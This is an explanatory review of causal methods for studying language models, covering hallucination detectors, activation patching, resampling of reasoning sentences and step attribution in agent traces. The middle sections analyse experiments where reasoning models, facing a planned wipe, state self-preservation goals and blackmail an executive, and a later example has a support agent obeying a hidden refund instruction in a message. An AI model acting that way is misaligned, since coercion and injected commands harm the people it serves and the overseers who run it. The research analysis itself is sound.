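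A detector may respond to something other than truth, so the answers need controls as well. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) cites an experiment by Levinstein and Herrmann on SAPLMA, an activation-based classifier. Negating the test sentences reduced its accuracy to chance, so it may have learned to recognise true sentences without negation. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) varies the type of fault to test whether scores based on activations also respond to irrelevant, incoherent or incomplete answers. The best layer for detecting factual errors was 30 or 31 for mathematics, but between 14 and 16 for history and counting.

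### An intervention on the detector

*CausalGaze* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents its detector as a move from passive observation to active causal intervention. The detector uses the model's attention weights, which determine how much information the model takes from each earlier token when it processes a later one.

1. Run the language model on a question and answer. Build a graph from one layer, with each token's activations as a node and the attention weights as the connections between nodes.
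2. For each connection, calculate how a tiny change in its weight would change the detector's loss, a number that measures how wrong its classification is.
3. Multiply that rate of change by the weight and drop the sign. This gives the sensitivity Sᵢⱼ = |Aᵢⱼ × ∂L/∂Aᵢⱼ|, where Aᵢⱼ is the weight and L the loss.
4. Use a small network to adjust the connections according to their weights and sensitivities.
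5. Have a second network classify the adjusted graph as fact or hallucination.

The language model finishes before any of the attention weights change and does not run again, so Sᵢⱼ estimates how much a connection affects the detector's error. To estimate the connection's effect on the answer, a researcher would have to change the attention weight while the language model was running and let it continue to its answer.

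Using the detector on new answers is also a problem because its loss depends on whether the answer is true, which is what the detector is meant to find out. Kong and colleagues don't explain what they use in place of the true label during testing. Using the label itself would give the detector information about the correct classification.

They tested the detector on Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Mistral 7B, with up to 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. It had a higher AUROC than ten baselines in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. HaluGNN, an earlier detector from the same group that uses the graph without adjusting it, usually came closest. The headline gain of 3.3 per cent on TruthfulQA matches only the result for Qwen2, where the AUROC rose from 0.839 to 0.868. For Llama 2 it rose from 0.8803 to 0.8805.

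Replacing the sensitivities with random numbers lowered the F1 score in all 12 combinations, and replacing them with a uniform value lowered it in 11. These results suggest that the sensitivities help with classification. However, the controls don't change the language model's attention, so they provide no evidence about what caused a hallucination.

Kong and colleagues assume that hallucinations react strongly to small interventions, while Luo and colleagues assume that hallucinated answers stay relatively stable and true ones shift. Both could be right, since one group perturbs a graph and the other adds to a prompt. Both detectors outperformed their baselines, so a good detection score doesn't show which account of hallucination is correct.

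*SEReDeEP* (2025) comes closer to a causal test because it intervenes in the language model. It adds noise to the attention weights and, separately, switches off eight randomly chosen multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of a layer that process each token independently. However, it reports only how the detector's scores change. Linking these components to hallucination would require checking whether the answers became more or less accurate.

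### Activation patching

An internal intervention changes a model's activations during a run to measure the effect on the output. The most common form is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with two prompts.

1. Run "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and save the activations.
2. Run "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome".
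3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but replace the activation at one layer and token position with the saved one from the Eiffel Tower run.

If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation is enough to carry at least part of the difference between the prompts. Let x be the Colosseum prompt, x′ the Eiffel Tower prompt, Z the chosen activation, and Y the log-odds of "Paris" against "Rome". Then

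total effect = Y(x′) − Y(x)

indirect effect = Y(x, with Z set to its value under x′) − Y(x)

Suppose Y is −4 for the Colosseum, +4 for the Eiffel Tower, and +2 after the patch. The total effect is 8 and the indirect effect is 6, so the patch recovers 75 per cent of the difference. Patching a different activation might also recover 75 per cent, because several parts of the network can carry the same information, so the percentages don't have to add up to 100.

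Activation patching can provide evidence that detection can't, but its results depend on the choice of prompts. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) notes that the counterfactual prompt "essentially defines the task". Its study of multiple-choice questions uses one set of prompts that changes the letter of the correct option and another that changes the option's content. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum in a prompt changes the age, country and type of building as well as the city. That makes the edit a compound treatment, and the patch is one too, because it may carry information about all of these differences.

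Some researchers create the contrast with random noise instead. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, uses activations from a real alternative input. It cites earlier arguments that real activations keep each component at a value it could take, whereas noise or a fixed constant may push the network into a state that no text would produce.

A case study in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows why such interventions are needed. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many separate features. One feature in Llama 3.1 8B was reliably active just before the model invented a number, for example after the words "at the age of", so it works well as a warning sign. But the model still invented numbers when the researchers set the feature to 0 or −20. The feature was not necessary for the error in these examples, although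 it could be one of several components that can each produce it.

### Early and late sources of factual errors

*Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) used patching to find where factual errors arise. It tested three older models, Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J 6B, on about 80,000 simple prompts such as "The capital city of France is". Earlier research suggested that when models complete such prompts, MLPs first retrieve facts about the subject, and attention in later layers then selects the relevant one.

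Yu and colleagues classified the errors by decoding the MLP outputs for the subject as next-token predictions. If the correct answer did not rank in the top 1 per cent of the vocabulary at any layer, they called the error an enrichment hallucination, meaning that the model had failed to retrieve the fact. If it did but the model still chose another answer, they called the error an extraction hallucination. Extraction hallucinations made up 78 per cent of Llama 2's errors but only 33 per cent of GPT-J's.

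They then tested this account by intervening. Let o be the correct answer, o′ the model's wrong answer, and y the logarithm of p(o′)/p(o), which is positive when the model assigns o′ a higher probability than o.

1. Run the prompt, and record y and the activations.
2. Add random noise to the numbers that represent the subject, and keep only the noise that makes the model prefer the correct answer.
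3. Run the noisy prompt again with one activation set to its value from step 1, and measure how y changes.

The largest effects came from MLPs in the lower layers for enrichment hallucinations and from attention in the upper layers for extraction hallucinations. These results are better causal evidence than any of the detection scores, because the intervention changes the model and the outcome measures how strongly the model itself favors a true answer over a false one.

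The procedure is not entirely clear, though. In the steps they describe, Yu and colleagues put an activation from the wrong run into the corrected run, which tests whether it can bring the error back. But they explain the effect as the result of putting an activation from the corrected run into the wrong one, which tests whether it can remove the error. These tests can give different results. If either of two faulty components is enough to cause an error, adding one fault to the corrected run brings the error back, but repairing only one in the wrong run doesn't remove it.

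*Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) sets out the usual procedure, which starts with a prompt that gives the expected answer, corrupts that prompt, and then restores one component at a time. Yu and colleagues had to start with a wrong answer and search for noise that happened to correct it. The noise left the wrong answer in place 86 per cent of the time for enrichment hallucinations and 45 per cent for extraction hallucinations. For enrichment hallucinations, the measured effects therefore describe only the minority of noise draws that corrected the error, and these may not be typical.

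If some errors persist under noise nearly twice as often as others, hallucinations as a class are neither stable nor fragile. A detector that relies on either property may therefore work on GPT-J, where retrieval failures dominate, but do worse on Llama 2.

Yu and colleagues also used their results to reduce errors. They trained each model on questions it had answered wrongly, with an added goal that strengthened the correct answer in the MLPs and favoured it over the wrong answer in the attention outputs. On reworded versions of questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Llama 2's accuracy was 47.6 per cent, compared with 41.8 per cent after ordinary training. It also kept more of its previously correct answers (95.5 against 82.3 per cent). The comparison doesn't include applying the same goal to other layers, so the gain may not depend on finding the right layers.

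### Prompt edits and patches on the same cases

If a prompt edit and an internal intervention pointed to the same cause of the same error, each result would support the other. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) comes close to this comparison, but it studies suggested answers in prompts rather than hallucination. It runs models on prompts with and without a suggested answer and copies activations between the two runs, which is called patching. Patching the tokens in the question and the filler tokens in the response recovered 16.2 per cent of the prompt's effect on a small Gemma 4 model and 19.3 per cent on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. This was consistently more than patching the same number of random tokens recovered, by a factor of about 2.3 to 8.1. These positions therefore carry some of the effect, but patching them leaves more than 80 per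 cent unrecovered.

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents and places relevant passages in the prompt. Removing these passages is a natural prompt edit for studying hallucination. If an unsupported claim disappears when a passage is removed, the passage contributed to the claim.

*Anchored Confabulation* (2026) tested this with 160 questions that each require three linked facts. With passages in the prompt, its measure of confident hallucination peaked at 0.656 when the researchers also supplied one of the three facts. When they asked the same questions without the passages, supplying one fact lowered the measure from 0.594 to 0.534, but the change was not statistically significant. The paper concludes that the passages and the supplied fact interact, because the passages make the model's guesses about the other two facts look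 better supported.

Removing passages also makes the prompt much shorter and changes its format. Replacing them with irrelevant passages of the same length would show how much of the difference comes from their content. The explanation about apparent support is a claim about what happens inside the model, so testing it would require intervening on the model's internals as it answers the same questions.

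*Attributing Response to Context* (2025) uses differences in Jensen-Shannon divergence to link a system's responses to sentences in the retrieved text. It applies the same measure to individual attention heads and MLPs, and finds that the most relevant heads are mostly in the higher layers. Ranking components this way doesn't by itself show that changing them would correct a false answer.

It is hard to find a study that removes passages and patches activations for the same hallucinated answers, then compares the two estimates, even though there is much work on internal interventions. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a review that emphasizes such interventions, counts 48 works that apply them to hallucination, 29 of them from 2026.

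Prompt edits and patching can give different estimates even when both are correct. Suppose a passage gives the wrong year for a treaty and the model copies it, but without the passage the model would recall the same wrong year from its training. Removing the passage doesn't change the answer, so the prompt edit gives an effect of zero. Patching could still show that, when the passage is present, the wrong year reaches the output through the activations at the passage's tokens. A developer needs the prompt edit to decide whether to delete the passage, and patching to find out how the model produced this particular answer.

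## What changes when the model's own earlier text is part of the prompt?

Everything a model writes becomes part of its input, so its text is both an effect of the prompt and a cause of what it writes next. For example, if a model copies a wrong year from a retrieved passage, that year can affect the rest of its answer. This matters most for reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, and for conversations, where the model's earlier replies remain in the input.

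Because of this double role, a sentence can predict the answer almost perfectly while having hardly any effect on it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) had a model decide whether to interview job applicants. When its reasoning included the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no", the decision was "no" 99 per cent of the time. But the sentence's own effect was tiny, because the earlier reasoning had already settled the decision.

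To measure that effect, a researcher keeps everything before the sentence fixed. The same model then generates the rest of the text many times after the original sentence and many times after a different one, and the researcher compares the average outcomes, as in the clinic-booking example. Generating text again from a chosen point is called resampling.

Macar and colleagues call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced the new text at that point, and off-policy otherwise. A handwritten sentence is usually off-policy, as is one copied from another model or from the same model's reasoning in a different context. The comparison works for either kind of edit, but an off-policy edit measures how the model responds to text that would not normally appear in its own reasoning.

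### Replacing one sentence at a time

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used resampling to find out which sentences matter in solutions to maths problems. They chose ten hard problems that a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model solved 25 to 75 per cent of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. For a sentence Sᵢ, the method has four steps.

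1. Keep everything before Sᵢ and have the model continue 100 times. Each continuation begins with a new sentence, Tᵢ.
2. Keep everything up to and including Sᵢ, and have the model continue 100 times from there.
3. Drop the continuations from step 1 in which Tᵢ means much the same as Sᵢ.
4. Compare the final answers in the two groups.

In step 3, a small language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Two sentences count as different if the cosine between their embeddings is below the median for the sentence pairs in the data. Because a median splits any set of pairs in half, this cut-off depends on which sentences are in the data and may not match a reader's judgement of whether two sentences mean the same thing.

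Step 4 uses Kullback-Leibler divergence,

importance(Sᵢ) = Σ P(k) ln[P(k)/Q(k)]

where k runs over the possible final answers, P is their distribution when the model replaces Sᵢ, and Q is their distribution when Sᵢ stays. Like the flip rate, this measure has no direction. With one right and one wrong answer, it is 0.22 whether keeping Sᵢ raises the chance of the right one from 0.5 to 0.8 or lowers it to 0.2. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) makes this criticism, and adds that shifts among irrelevant answers can inflate the measure.

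Earlier studies had instead interrupted the reasoning and forced the model to answer at once. That method can miss a sentence's effect on the reasoning that follows it. In one of the ten problems, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20, and the model first pursued that answer. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count. In sentence 13, the model started to convert the number to decimal, and the share of continuations that reached 19 rose sharply. Forcing an answer straight after sentence 13 produces no such rise, because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

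Across all 20 solutions, sentences that made a plan or expressed uncertainty were most important under resampling, while calculations were most important with forced answers. A calculation can be essential to the answer and still have little importance under resampling, because the model will nearly always carry it out once it has a plan.

The method takes a lot of compute. An average solution had 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, so sampling 100 continuations from every sentence would mean generating roughly 30 million tokens for a single solution.

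A low importance score also doesn't show that a step was useless. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* gives the example of a logical expression that a strong model evaluates correctly when it resumes from any point in its reasoning. Every step then scores zero, because the model can always redo the work.

### When a deleted thought comes back

A sentence that matters can still score low if the model writes it again a few lines later. *Thought Branches* therefore measures how hard a sentence's content is to remove, which it calls resilience.

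1. Delete the sentence and resample from that point.
2. Find the sentence in the new text whose embedding is closest to the deleted one.
3. If the two are similar enough, resample again from the point where the content came back.
4. Stop when nothing in the new text is similar enough, or after a set number of rounds.

The resilience score is the number of rounds the content survived. Macar and colleagues recompute importance using only continuations in which the content never returns, and call the result counterfactual++ importance.

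Macar and colleagues applied both measures to a scenario adapted from Anthropic's research on blackmail by AI agents. The model plays Alex, a company's email assistant. It reads that an executive called Kyle will have it wiped at 5 pm, and that Kyle is having an affair. They took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Qwen3-235B, and generated 100 continuations per sentence. GPT-4.1 mini sorted the outcomes into six types, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

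Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds, the fewest of any type. Their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that formed a plan, such as threatening to expose the affair, had higher importance and were harder to remove. The types had differed little on the simpler measure from *Thought Anchors*.

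With two equally likely outcomes, an importance of 0.001 to 0.003 would correspond to a shift of two to four percentage points. Chance alone would usually produce a larger shift, since two batches of 100 continuations drawn from the same evenly split distribution have an average divergence of about 0.01. Averages as low as 0.001 suggest that most continuations ended the same way with or without the sentence, or that the calculation pooled or smoothed the counts. In either case, these values show no sign of a large effect.

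Macar and colleagues suggest that the model writes these sentences to rationalise its decision, but they describe the result as a null finding and don't treat it as definitive. Deleting "My primary goal is survival" leaves the emails about the wipe in the prompt, where they could still influence the decision through the model's activations. The result is therefore evidence about the effect of writing the sentence, and a researcher would have to change the emails to find the effect of the threat itself.

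The high score for plans is harder to interpret, because counterfactual++ importance depends on what the model writes after the edit. Suppose 60 of 100 continuations end in blackmail whether or not the sentence stating the plan is deleted. Runs that end in blackmail will usually state the plan again, so suppose 50 of those 60 do, and only 4 of the other 40.

| | Ends in blackmail | Ends otherwise | Blackmail rate |
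|---|---|---|---|
| All continuations | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Plan never returns | 10 | 36 | 22% |

Because the filter removed most of the blackmail runs, comparing 22 per cent with 60 per cent gives an importance of 0.30 for a sentence that had no effect.

Repeated resampling can avoid this if the researcher restarts each run at the first sentence that repeats the plan and keeps every run. It then estimates the effect of banning the plan from the rest of the reasoning. However, the published procedure restarts from the closest match, which may not be the first one. It also stops after a maximum number of rounds and excludes runs in which the plan still survives from the importance estimate. The most resilient sentences are most likely to lose runs this way.

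### Handwritten and resampled sentences

Researchers have often tested whether reasoning matters by inserting a new sentence into it. Macar and colleagues compared this with resampling in the blackmail scenario and a similar whistleblowing scenario. With both methods, they tried to add sentences that might deter the model, such as expressions of doubt or questions about ethics. The off-policy sentences were handwritten or taken from another model or from the same model in a different context. For the on-policy edits, they had the model generate many candidates at the chosen point and kept those whose embeddings matched the intended meaning.

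The off-policy edits had almost no effect on how often the model engaged in blackmail or whistleblowing. The resampled sentences had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the behaviour.

The immediate reactions were less different. Macar and colleagues also classified the text just around each edit in the blackmail scenario.

| Edit | No effect | Acknowledged | Plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|
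| Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% |

Handwritten sentences changed the immediate plan almost as often as resampled ones. If they had little effect on the outcome, the model must usually have returned to blackmail later or replaced one coercive plan with another. In one example, the handwritten sentence "is this really the right approach?" shifted the model's reasoning from Kyle's passcode to how to exploit his affair.

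In slides from March 2026, Macar and colleagues suggest that the model ignores or overwrites an off-policy sentence because it treats the sentence as "not me" or "not relevant". The second explanation fits the evidence better, because sentences the same model had written in another context did no better than handwritten ones. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, found that recent models detect changes to a chain of thought with only very modest accuracy, and about equally well in their own reasoning and in other models'. A model could still respond differently to unfamiliar text that it fails to identify when asked.

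Off-policy edits can have large effects. When Macar and colleagues inserted sentences into solutions to maths problems, handwritten sentences changed the immediate plan 64.7 per cent of the time and resampled ones did so 55.1 per cent of the time. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) tested a robot-control model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. When the instruction named the wrong object, inserting reasoning about the right one recovered 47.8 percentage points of the success rate lost to the wrong instruction. When the instruction was correct, inserting reasoning about the wrong object lowered the success rate by 20.8 points.

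Replacing or deleting the whole chain of thought can also change more than its content. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies a model that decides whether to intervene. Cutting its reasoning short changed many of its decisions, but disrupting the format had a similar effect. It pushed the model towards the decisions it makes without reasoning. With the format controlled, the content had a measurable but modest effect.

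*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) inserts the same reasoning about a right-turn exit into every navigation example and attributes any change in the decision to the content of the reasoning. That attribution is correct for the exact text inserted. But if a picture shows no such exit, the reasoning also contradicts the scene. The insertion is then a compound treatment, and the decision may change because of the contradiction.

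### Does choosing by meaning also choose something else?

A language model receives only text, so a sentence written by a researcher would have the same effect as an identical one generated by the model. Any difference between the effects of on-policy and researcher-written sentences must therefore come from their wording and how it fits the preceding text. Choosing sentences for their meaning doesn't hold the wording or its fit constant.

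The published examples suggest that one of these features might be specificity. One handwritten sentence, "Actually, I'm not sure about this", expresses doubt that could go almost anywhere. One resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", also expresses doubt, but it is a specific objection to the idea just before it, where the model wrote that Kyle's lover might have his passcode. Testing a handwritten objection to the same idea would show how much of the advantage comes from being specific.

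Macar and colleagues gave an AI agent access to the model's token probabilities while it wrote the edits. Those edits still had less effect than resampled sentences, so making a sentence likely isn't enough to match resampling. A sentence such as "But I'm not sure" can be quite likely without raising any specific objection.

Removing the original sentence may also affect the results. Macar and colleagues describe the off-policy sentences as insertions and the resampled ones as replacements. If the original sentence was kept for insertions but removed for replacements, the comparison combines the effect of adding doubt with the effect of deleting a step towards blackmail. This problem would be worse in the main test, which used the five positions in each trace where replacing the original sentence had the largest effect. Results at random positions were similar, which is somewhat reassuring.

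An unfiltered resample would be a useful baseline here, as a paraphrase is for a gender edit. The researcher would replace the original sentence with whatever the model generates at that point, regardless of its meaning, and measure how often the run still ends in blackmail. The effect of doubt would be the difference between that rate and the rate when the replacement expresses doubt. This estimate would apply only to the kind of doubt this model expresses at this point in the run, and doubt expressed in other ways might have a different effect.

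### Moving reasoning from one prompt to another

Resampling can also show whether a prompt affects the answer through the model's written reasoning. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They found 40 questions on which the hint raised the chance of the suggested answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked a chain of thought that ended in the suggested answer without mentioning the hint. They then did the following for every sentence i in that chain of thought.

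1. Cut the chain of thought off after sentence i.
2. Place the remaining text after the same question without the hint.
3. Have the model continue 100 times, and count how often it gives the suggested answer.

This is like activation patching, but with text in place of activations. If x is the question without the hint and R₁…Rᵢ are the first i sentences written with it, the quantity is

E[Y | x, do(reasoning so far = R₁…Rᵢ)] − E[Y | x]

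where Y is 1 if the model gives the suggested answer. The difference usually grew gradually as i increased, with no single sentence responsible for most of it. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", because the hint seems to influence many small choices along the way.

However, they chose each chain of thought because it ended in the suggested answer. Any reasoning that ends in B will tend to lead the model to B as more of the reasoning goes into the prompt, whether or not a hint produced it. The rise is therefore expected, and only its gradual shape is informative. Repeating the test with reasoning from unhinted runs that also ended in B would show what an ordinary mistake looks like. To estimate how much of the hint's effect passes through the text, a researcher should transplant hinted reasoning chosen at random, whatever answer it led to.

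Their finding that the word "Wait" appeared 30 per cent less often with a hint doesn't have this problem, because it comes from all the runs. It suggests the hint made the model less likely to reconsider.

Macar and colleagues asked a similar question about bias in hiring. They gave Qwen3-8B eight CVs under names that suggest different genders and ethnicities. For each combination of CV and name, they took 500 chains of thought and resampled once from each sentence. They grouped similar sentences and measured how much each group raised or lowered the chance of an interview. The model's decisions favoured Black women over white men, and sentences that were more common for Black women tended to have more favourable effects, though the correlation was weak (r = 0.25).

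They also estimate that the appearance of particular sentences accounts for 77.5 per cent of the name's effect. They used a regression without resampling, and it can attribute part of the effect to sentences that only report a decision the model has already made, such as "Therefore, the answer is no".

### Replacing the model's side of a conversation

In a conversation, the model's earlier replies can affect its final answer in the same way as its reasoning does. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on 627 tasks, including writing code, querying databases and solving maths problems. GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B each received every task once as a complete instruction and once in pieces, with a simulated user revealing one piece per turn. All five models did worse when the instruction came in pieces.

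Li and colleagues then replaced all of the model's replies before the last with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the model write its final reply again. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.027 over 2,973 conversations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.013 to 0.041).

This small average combines large effects in both directions. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that require the model to call functions and fell by 0.133 on coding tasks. Scores also fell by 0.149 for DeepSeek V3.2, while the other four models improved. A plausible reason for the drop in coding is that the earlier replies contained work the model could reuse.

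"Acknowledged" is also much shorter than most replies, so the improvement might have come from shortening the prompt. Li and colleagues tested this by repeating the word until it matched the length of each original reply. On 264 conversations, scores rose by 0.069 with the short replacement and by 0.068 with the long one. Length alone doesn't seem to explain the effect, although the confidence interval for the difference, −0.039 to 0.035, is wide.

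The replacement still removes facts, mistakes, tone and formatting at once. It is also off-policy, since none of these models would normally answer a request by writing "Acknowledged" forty times. Rewording the original replies would show how much of the effect comes from what the model told the user.

### What the recorded messages leave out

Li and colleagues reused the simulated user's messages unchanged, although the content and wording of each one depended on the conversation before it. Suppose a user wants a clinic appointment and the model writes, "Would you prefer the morning?" The user answers, "Yes, please." If "Acknowledged" replaces the question, the user's answer no longer makes sense, and the conversation no longer shows that the user prefers the morning.

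The recorded messages can also preserve information that the edit was supposed to remove. If the user had written, "No, I said Thursday, not Tuesday", the prompt would still show that the model got the day wrong and would include the correct day.

The user's messages are a mediator, so holding them fixed gives only the direct effect of the model's earlier replies, a limit Li and colleagues state clearly. A developer deciding which replies to keep in the model's input can use the direct effect, because the user still sees the original replies and responds to them. A developer who wants to train the model to reply differently needs the total effect, and estimating it would require letting the user respond again after each edit.

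### At least one helpful edit

To find out which replies mattered, Li and colleagues selected 237 conversations in which a model had done worse when given the instruction in pieces than when given it all at once. They replaced one earlier reply at a time with "Acknowledged" and had the model regenerate its later replies to the recorded user messages. In 63.7 per cent of the conversations, at least one of these edits improved the final score. For tasks scored as right or wrong, at least one edit turned failure into success in 48.4 per cent of 157 conversations.

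These figures don't show that one bad reply caused half of the failures, because a conversation that failed by bad luck may succeed when rerun without any edit. Each conversation had about six reruns, one for each reply. Suppose no edit has any effect, but every rerun has a 10 per cent chance of success. The chance of at least one success in six reruns is then 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 per cent, close to the reported 48.4 per cent. The true chance of success without an edit may be higher or lower than 10 per cent, and probably varies between conversations.

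Selecting failures also makes the average effect look better. A score of 0 can't get worse, so in those 157 conversations an edit could only raise the score or leave it unchanged. The average gain across the 237 conversations was 0.148, but it would probably have been positive even if the edits had no effect.

The earlier experiment, which replaced all the replies at once, avoids this problem because it included conversations that had originally succeeded. On the right-or-wrong tasks, 303 of 595 failures became successes and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. If the two runs differed only by chance, we would expect about as many changes in each direction. The evidence for a real benefit is the net gain of 108 successes, or 5.6 per cent of the conversations. Reporting only that 51 per cent of failures became successes would greatly exaggerate the benefit.

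The single-reply edits also suggest that some conversations were so fragile that almost any change could rescue them. On average, 31.5 per cent of the edits in a conversation helped. If every edit had that same chance of helping, independently of the others, about 90 per cent of conversations with six replies would have at least one helpful edit, but only 63.7 per cent did. When one edit helped, usually another did too. The same pattern would also occur if several replies had repeated the same mistake.

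Li and colleagues checked whether the effects were repeatable. In 60 conversations, they took the edit with the largest effect and ran it twice more at temperature 0. In 43 of the 60, all three runs agreed on whether the edit helped, harmed or made no difference. Of all pairs of runs of the same edit, 81.1 per cent agreed. The results therefore varied even at temperature 0, and because these edits were chosen for their large effects, some of those effects were likely partly due to chance.

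But all these reruns included the edit. A conversation that succeeds three times with an edited reply might also have succeeded three times with the original reply. Researchers could find out how much of the 63.7 per cent comes from the edits by rerunning each failure about six times with its original replies and counting how often at least one run succeeds.

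## How is the causal effect of one step in an agent run defined and estimated?

When an agent fails, its developer usually has the full trace and wants to know which step to fix. In the clinic-booking example, the suspected step was the search that covered only Tuesday. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents a formal method for testing such a suspicion, with open-source software.

### A run as a causal model

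Shah writes a run as

τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y]

The state sₖ is the model's full input at step k, including its instructions, tool descriptions and the messages so far. The model samples the action aₖ from its policy π(· | sₖ), which gives the probability of each possible action in that state. The environment returns the observation oₖ, such as a web page, which becomes part of the next state. When the run ends, a rule supplied by the developer gives it a score y between 0 and 1. Here, 1 means that the run failed.

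An intervention changes one of these elements at step k, and the agent then makes all its later decisions again. Those decisions are random, so Shah runs the agent forward many times and compares the distributions of outcomes. The software offers five interventions.

| Intervention | In the clinic example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Resample the action | The agent chooses its search again | Did the failure depend on which action the agent happened to draw? |
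| Force an action | The agent searches the whole week | Would this particular action have avoided the failure? |
| Replace an observation | The website shows a free slot on Tuesday | Did the failure depend on this tool result? |
| Edit the context | The user's request now includes "any day is fine" | Did the failure depend on something in the agent's input? |
| Change the model | Another model takes over at step two | Would that model have recovered from here? |

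Shah bases attribution on resampling. Nobody has to invent an alternative action, and the new action is always on-policy. However, resampling can't measure the effect of an action that the agent always takes. If the agent always searches only the free day in the calendar, resampling produces the same search every time and the estimated effect is zero, even if searching the whole week would always have led to a booking. In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) therefore recommends reading each effect alongside the share of resamples in which the action changed.

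Forcing an action avoids this problem, but the result depends on the chosen alternative. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) describes CausalFlow, a system that replaces a step with a feasible alternative and checks whether the run then succeeds. A success shows that the run could still be rescued at that step, but it doesn't mean the agent went wrong there. For example, phoning the clinic at step three might get an appointment even though the agent's mistake was the search at step two.

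*Bridge Evidence* (2026) gives a real example of replacing an observation. It deletes one of the ten documents that a search returned, keeps everything before that point, and lets the agent continue. It repeats this for every document at every search step, and attributes any later difference to the deleted document alone. However, if the agent samples its actions, two continuations can differ even when nothing has been deleted. The deletion also changes the ranking as well as the content, since deleting the third document moves the fourth into third place.

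Editing the context raises all the earlier concerns about wording and unstated facts. Changing the model affects every decision from step k onwards, so it is better for comparing models than for assessing one step.

### Why an irrelevant step can appear to matter

To estimate the effect of step k, Shah keeps the earlier steps fixed, resamples step k, runs the agent forward K times, and compares the failure rate with the observed outcome. The difficulty is that resampling step k also resamples everything after it.

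In one of Shah's examples, a customer-support agent receives a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund, and writes a confirmation. Suppose the lookup does not affect later steps, the agent decides to refund 40 per cent of the time when it redoes the decision step, and it carries out that decision 95 per cent of the time. (These figures are invented.) Let Rₖ be the failure rate when the agent keeps every step before k and redoes the rest.

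| Step k | Rₖ | Run-forward effect, 1 − Rₖ | Own share, Rₖ₊₁ − Rₖ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the order | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0 |
| 2. Decide to refund | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| 3. Issue the refund | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4. Write the confirmation | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The lookup has the same run-forward effect as the decision, because an agent that repeats the lookup also decides again whether to refund. Whatever the numbers, if a step has no influence on anything later, redoing the run from that step gives the same failure rate as redoing it from the next one. Mahale proves this for a small artificial system, in which a step with no path to the outcome has the same run-forward effect as the decisive step after it. Because the two effects are equal, sampling more continuations won't distinguish the steps.

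The problem comes from comparing reruns with one recorded outcome. The last column of the table compares two sets of reruns, one that keeps step k and one that redoes it. This comparison needs no extra continuations, because the runs that start at step k + 1 already keep step k. The shares add up to 0.62, the effect of redoing the whole run, and the lookup's share is zero. Bogdan and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for sentences in a chain of thought.

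A step's own share still mixes the agent's choice with the environment's response, because keeping a step in the record also keeps its observation. If a website happened to be down when the agent searched it, the outage counts against the agent's choice to search. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) argue in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* that existing credit assignment methods often fail to separate an agent's skill from this kind of luck. One way to separate them is to repeat the original action many times and let the environment produce a new response each time.

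### The last step with an effect

Shah handles the run-forward problem differently, by identifying the last step whose effect has a confidence interval excluding zero. Shah calls this step the point of commitment, because redoing the decision at any later step no longer rescues the run. In an artificial three-step system where the middle step determined the outcome, the rule identified that step.

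In the refund example, the rule applied to exact failure rates picks step 3, the call that issues the refund, because that step has an effect of 0.05. But Shah describes blaming this call as a category error, because the call only carries out a decision the agent has already made. The rule picks the decision instead if the agent always carries out what it decides, or if there are too few continuations to detect the call's small effect. The rule could therefore pick the decision when a developer runs 10 continuations per step and the call when they run 1,000.

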